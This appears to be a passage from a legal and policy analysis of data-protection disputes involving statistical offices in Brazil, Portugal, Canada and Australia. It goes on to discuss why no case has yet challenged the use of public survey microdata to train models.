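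The list would have covered 226 million customers, according to *A (in)constitucionalidade da Medida Provisória nº 954/2020 no julgamento da ADI 6387* (Furtado and Bezerra, 2023). The Brazilian bar association and several political parties challenged the measure at the Supreme Court. By 22 April, IBGE was already sending requests to the companies. *Please do not share* (Zanatta and Rielli) reports that Justice Rosa Weber suspended the measure two days later and that the full court confirmed her decision by ten votes to one on 7 May. Zanatta and Rielli's organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, had intervened in the case to oppose the measure.

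The government had a reasonable argument. IBGE has a legal duty of confidentiality, so the data would only have passed between two holders bound to secrecy, a kind of transfer the Court had accepted in an earlier case. IBGE pointed out that telephone directories used to print the same details. IBGE needed addresses to choose people from every region, and the government said that access to more customers' details would make the sample more reliable.

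The Court did not think this justified taking everyone's details. According to the summary in the Brazilian Federal Supreme Court's *Case Law Compilation* (2021), the Court objected that the measure did not specify which statistics IBGE would produce or why it needed the data, and provided no technical means of preventing leaks or misuse. It also thought the retention period was too long, because IBGE could keep the list for up to 30 days after the emergency to finish its work. A comparison with an existing survey especially weakened the case for the measure. To measure the effects of Covid-19, IBGE had started from 211,000 households that took part in its regular survey in early 2019 and selected those with a telephone number on file. The measure would have given it the details of more than a thousand customers for each of those households.

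The bar association had relied on the German judgment, which does not fit the case perfectly. The German court had said that statistics do not need a strictly defined purpose, while the Brazilian court faulted the measure for its vague purpose. The rulings are compatible because the German exemption depends on strong safeguards, which the Brazilian measure lacked. The Brazilian data were also contact details that people had given to telephone companies, not survey answers given to a statistics office.

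The measure required IBGE to publish a data protection impact report under Brazil's general data protection law, but it set no deadline, and the main parts of that law were not yet in force. The bar association calculated that companies would have to hand over the data by 27 April, ten days after the measure took effect. IBGE could therefore have received the whole list before it assessed the risks of the transfer.

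The Brazilian Federal Supreme Court does not list the missing report among its reasons for ruling against the measure. However, the government could not answer questions about purpose, necessity and security that a proper assessment would have had to address. Justice Luiz Fux came closest to making this connection. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Conseil Fédéral de l’Ordre des Avocats Brésiliens c. le Président Bolsonaro* (2021) quotes his opinion that the measure lacked the transparency and information needed to weigh statistical needs against people's rights. The one dissenter, Justice Marco Aurélio, wanted Congress to examine the measure first.

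Congress never voted on the measure, and the case became moot in November 2020. By then IBGE had published its household survey for April to June without the list. Furtado and Bezerra regard this as proof that IBGE never needed everyone's details. It proves that IBGE could carry out the survey, but not that the survey reached as many people as it normally would.

The ruling undermines the idea that transferring survey records is harmless as long as the recipient promises confidentiality. If a Brazilian ministry asked IBGE for identifiable answers to train a model, it would have to explain what the model was for and why a smaller sample would not be enough. The ruling provides much less protection for people whose answers are in a public file that IBGE considers anonymous.

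### The Portuguese census fine

Portugal held its census in the spring of 2021, and about six million people answered online. The National Institute of Statistics (INE) hired the American company Cloudflare to protect the website and deliver its pages. Cloudflare has servers in many countries, so census answers could pass through places without European data protection. Several people complained to the Portuguese regulator, CNPD, during the census, according to *Fine in the amount of 4,3 million euros* by Moldova's National Center for Personal Data Protection.

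On 27 April 2021 the CNPD gave INE 12 hours to stop sending data to the United States and other countries without adequate protection, as described in Chambers' *Portuguese Data Protection Authority Orders the Suspension of Data Transfers* (2021). The decision to fine INE is dated 2 November 2022, according to DLA Piper's *Portuguese Data Protection Authority fines the National Institute of Statistics* (2022), and the CNPD announced it that December.

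IAPP's *CNPD fines National Institute of Statistics 4M euros* (2022) lists five infringements. The table matches them with the articles cited in the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, an online list of fines, and includes an assessment of whether an office could commit the same infringement when publishing survey microdata.

| What INE did wrong | GDPR articles | Could it happen with a public survey file? |
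|---|---|---|
| Processed data on health and religion unlawfully | 9 | Yes, while the office is preparing the file |
| Did not inform respondents properly | 12 and 13 | Yes, when it collects the answers |
| Chose a subcontractor without enough care | 28 | Only if a contractor handles identifiable records |
| Allowed transfers abroad without adequate protection | 44 and 46 | Not if the file is truly anonymous |
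| Did not carry out a DPIA | 35 | Yes, for the work of making the file |

The first two infringements are closely related, because INE had not made it clear that people could leave some questions blank. Someone who thinks she must state her religion has not freely chosen to do so, which is probably why the CNPD considered the processing unlawful as well as badly explained. The same problem can arise in any survey that mixes compulsory and optional questions.

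The CNPD's finding on the missing DPIA cited the rule on large-scale use of sensitive data, which clearly covers a census with questions on health and religion. It also cited the duty to seek the data protection officer's advice, so the finding covers more than the missing document.

The CNPD reduced the five fines, which totalled €6.5 million, to a single fine of €4.3 million and noted that INE had no previous infringements, according to The Portugal News (2022). The CNPD also criticised INE for relying on the regulator to intervene instead of ensuring that the census complied with the law. Brasseur (2022) reports that the fine was a Portuguese record, well above the city of Lisbon's €1.25 million fine a year earlier. It was more than twice INE's 2021 surplus of nearly €1.8 million, but only about 72 cents for each person who answered online.

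INE said it would go to court, according to the newspaper Expresso (2022). The outcome of that challenge is unclear, so the CNPD's interpretation may not be final. The order of April 2021 took effect while people were still filling in their forms, but the fine came about 18 months after the census, too late to help anyone who had answered an optional question believing it was compulsory.

### Canada's bank records and Australia's census names

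Statistical offices can also get into trouble without breaking the law. In October 2018, Canadians learned that Statistics Canada planned to make banks hand over the transactions and account balances of several hundred thousand households. The agency wanted better spending figures than it was getting from its survey, which fewer and fewer people were willing to complete. It had already obtained credit histories from a credit bureau for a separate project. The Statistics Act allows the agency to demand records from businesses, so it did not need the customers' consent.

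More than a hundred people complained to the Privacy Commissioner, Daniel Therrien, and Statistics Canada put the bank project on hold before it had received any data. In December 2019, Therrien found that the agency had not shown either project, as designed, to be necessary and proportionate, though he did not conclude that it had broken the Privacy Act. He recommended that the agency redesign both projects, and it agreed. He also asked for a change in the law, because the Act did not require necessity and proportionality.

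The objection is much the same as in Brazil, but judges there could suspend the measure because it violated a constitutional right, while Therrien could only make recommendations. His findings show that a conclusion that something is lawful may tell respondents little, especially where the law was written before anyone could collect records of a household's every purchase. A statute that allows an office to publish records for "statistical" use leaves the same gap if nobody has to ask whether training a model on every column is necessary.

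In Australia the dispute was about keeping data longer. The Australian Bureau of Statistics used to destroy names and addresses once it had finished processing a census, usually after about 18 months. For the 2016 census it decided to keep them for up to four years so it could link census answers with other records. The Bureau's own staff had rated the privacy risks of this plan as very low.

The German court's rule that an office must delete names as soon as possible might not have prevented this, because how soon deletion is possible depends on what the office still wants to do with the names. If the office can add record linkage to its purposes, it can keep the names longer without breaking the rule. A deletion rule is therefore fairly weak unless someone outside the office also has to approve new purposes.

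The same form also had an optional question, in which the Bureau asked people whether the National Archives could keep their named answers and release them after 99 years. But people could not refuse to let the Bureau keep their names for linkage over the next four years. The difference has a practical reason, since linkage works badly if many people opt out, while the archives can manage with whoever agrees. An opt-out from a public file could use the same kind of question.

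No court ruled on the decision to keep names. The census website went offline on census night, which added to the public's distrust. Even so, about 95% of households responded, and an independent panel later judged the data to be comparable in quality to data from earlier censuses. The response rate is weak evidence that people accepted the policy, because refusing to take part could have led to a fine and people may well have responded despite disliking it.

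### Why there is no case about training data

There seems to have been no court ruling, fine or published complaint about anyone using public survey microdata to train or test a model, even though datasets such as Adult are old and widely used.

The first obstacle to enforcement is finding someone who can complain. Under the GDPR, people can complain to a regulator about the processing of their own personal data. If the Pennsylvania commuter complained about a laboratory in Berlin, she would have to persuade the regulator that one of the rows was hers. Otherwise, the laboratory would reply that the file is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply. If she succeeded, she would have shown that disclosure control had failed, and her more serious complaint would be against the office that published the file.

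She also has no contract with the laboratory. The terms of use are an agreement between the Census Bureau and whoever downloads the data, so the Bureau would normally be the one to enforce them. The criminal penalties in Title 13 do not apply to outside researchers. A US federal court would also require a concrete injury, which the use of a single row would rarely cause.

The person harmed most may be someone other than the survey respondent. A tenant rejected because of a model's output can sue the landlord for discrimination, but her case would be about the landlord's decision. Neither she nor the judge would need to know that the model was trained on survey answers, so a search for cases about survey data might miss even a successful claim.

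People who sued over a face dataset did not face these obstacles. In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset of about a million photographs from Flickr, to help researchers make face recognition fairer. Two Illinois residents found their photographs in it and sued IBM for releasing it, and Microsoft and Amazon for obtaining it. They could recognise themselves, and an Illinois law on biometric data let them sue for fixed sums without proving a financial loss. A judge allowed much of the case against IBM to go ahead. Microsoft and Amazon won their cases in 2022, largely because too little of their conduct had taken place in Illinois. IBM was sued even though it wanted to make models fairer, as many users of Adult and folktables do.

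The lack of cases about survey data is therefore poor evidence that respondents are content or that the practice is lawful. The existing cases are also not a representative sample of what statistical offices do. Censuses attract complaints because they reach everybody at once, while the CPS samples a small part of the population and few of its respondents know that a public file exists. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker ranks the Portuguese fine against INE second among 358 in the public sector and education, but offices that nobody has complained about may have made the same mistakes.

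A first case could begin without anyone finding their own record in the data, because regulators can open investigations themselves and Article 80(2) of the GDPR allows countries to let privacy organisations complain without an individual's mandate. Such an organisation would probably do better to challenge a European statistical office's privacy notice than a researcher's model, because it could rely on what the EU Court of Justice said in *EDPS v SRB* about telling people who will receive their data.
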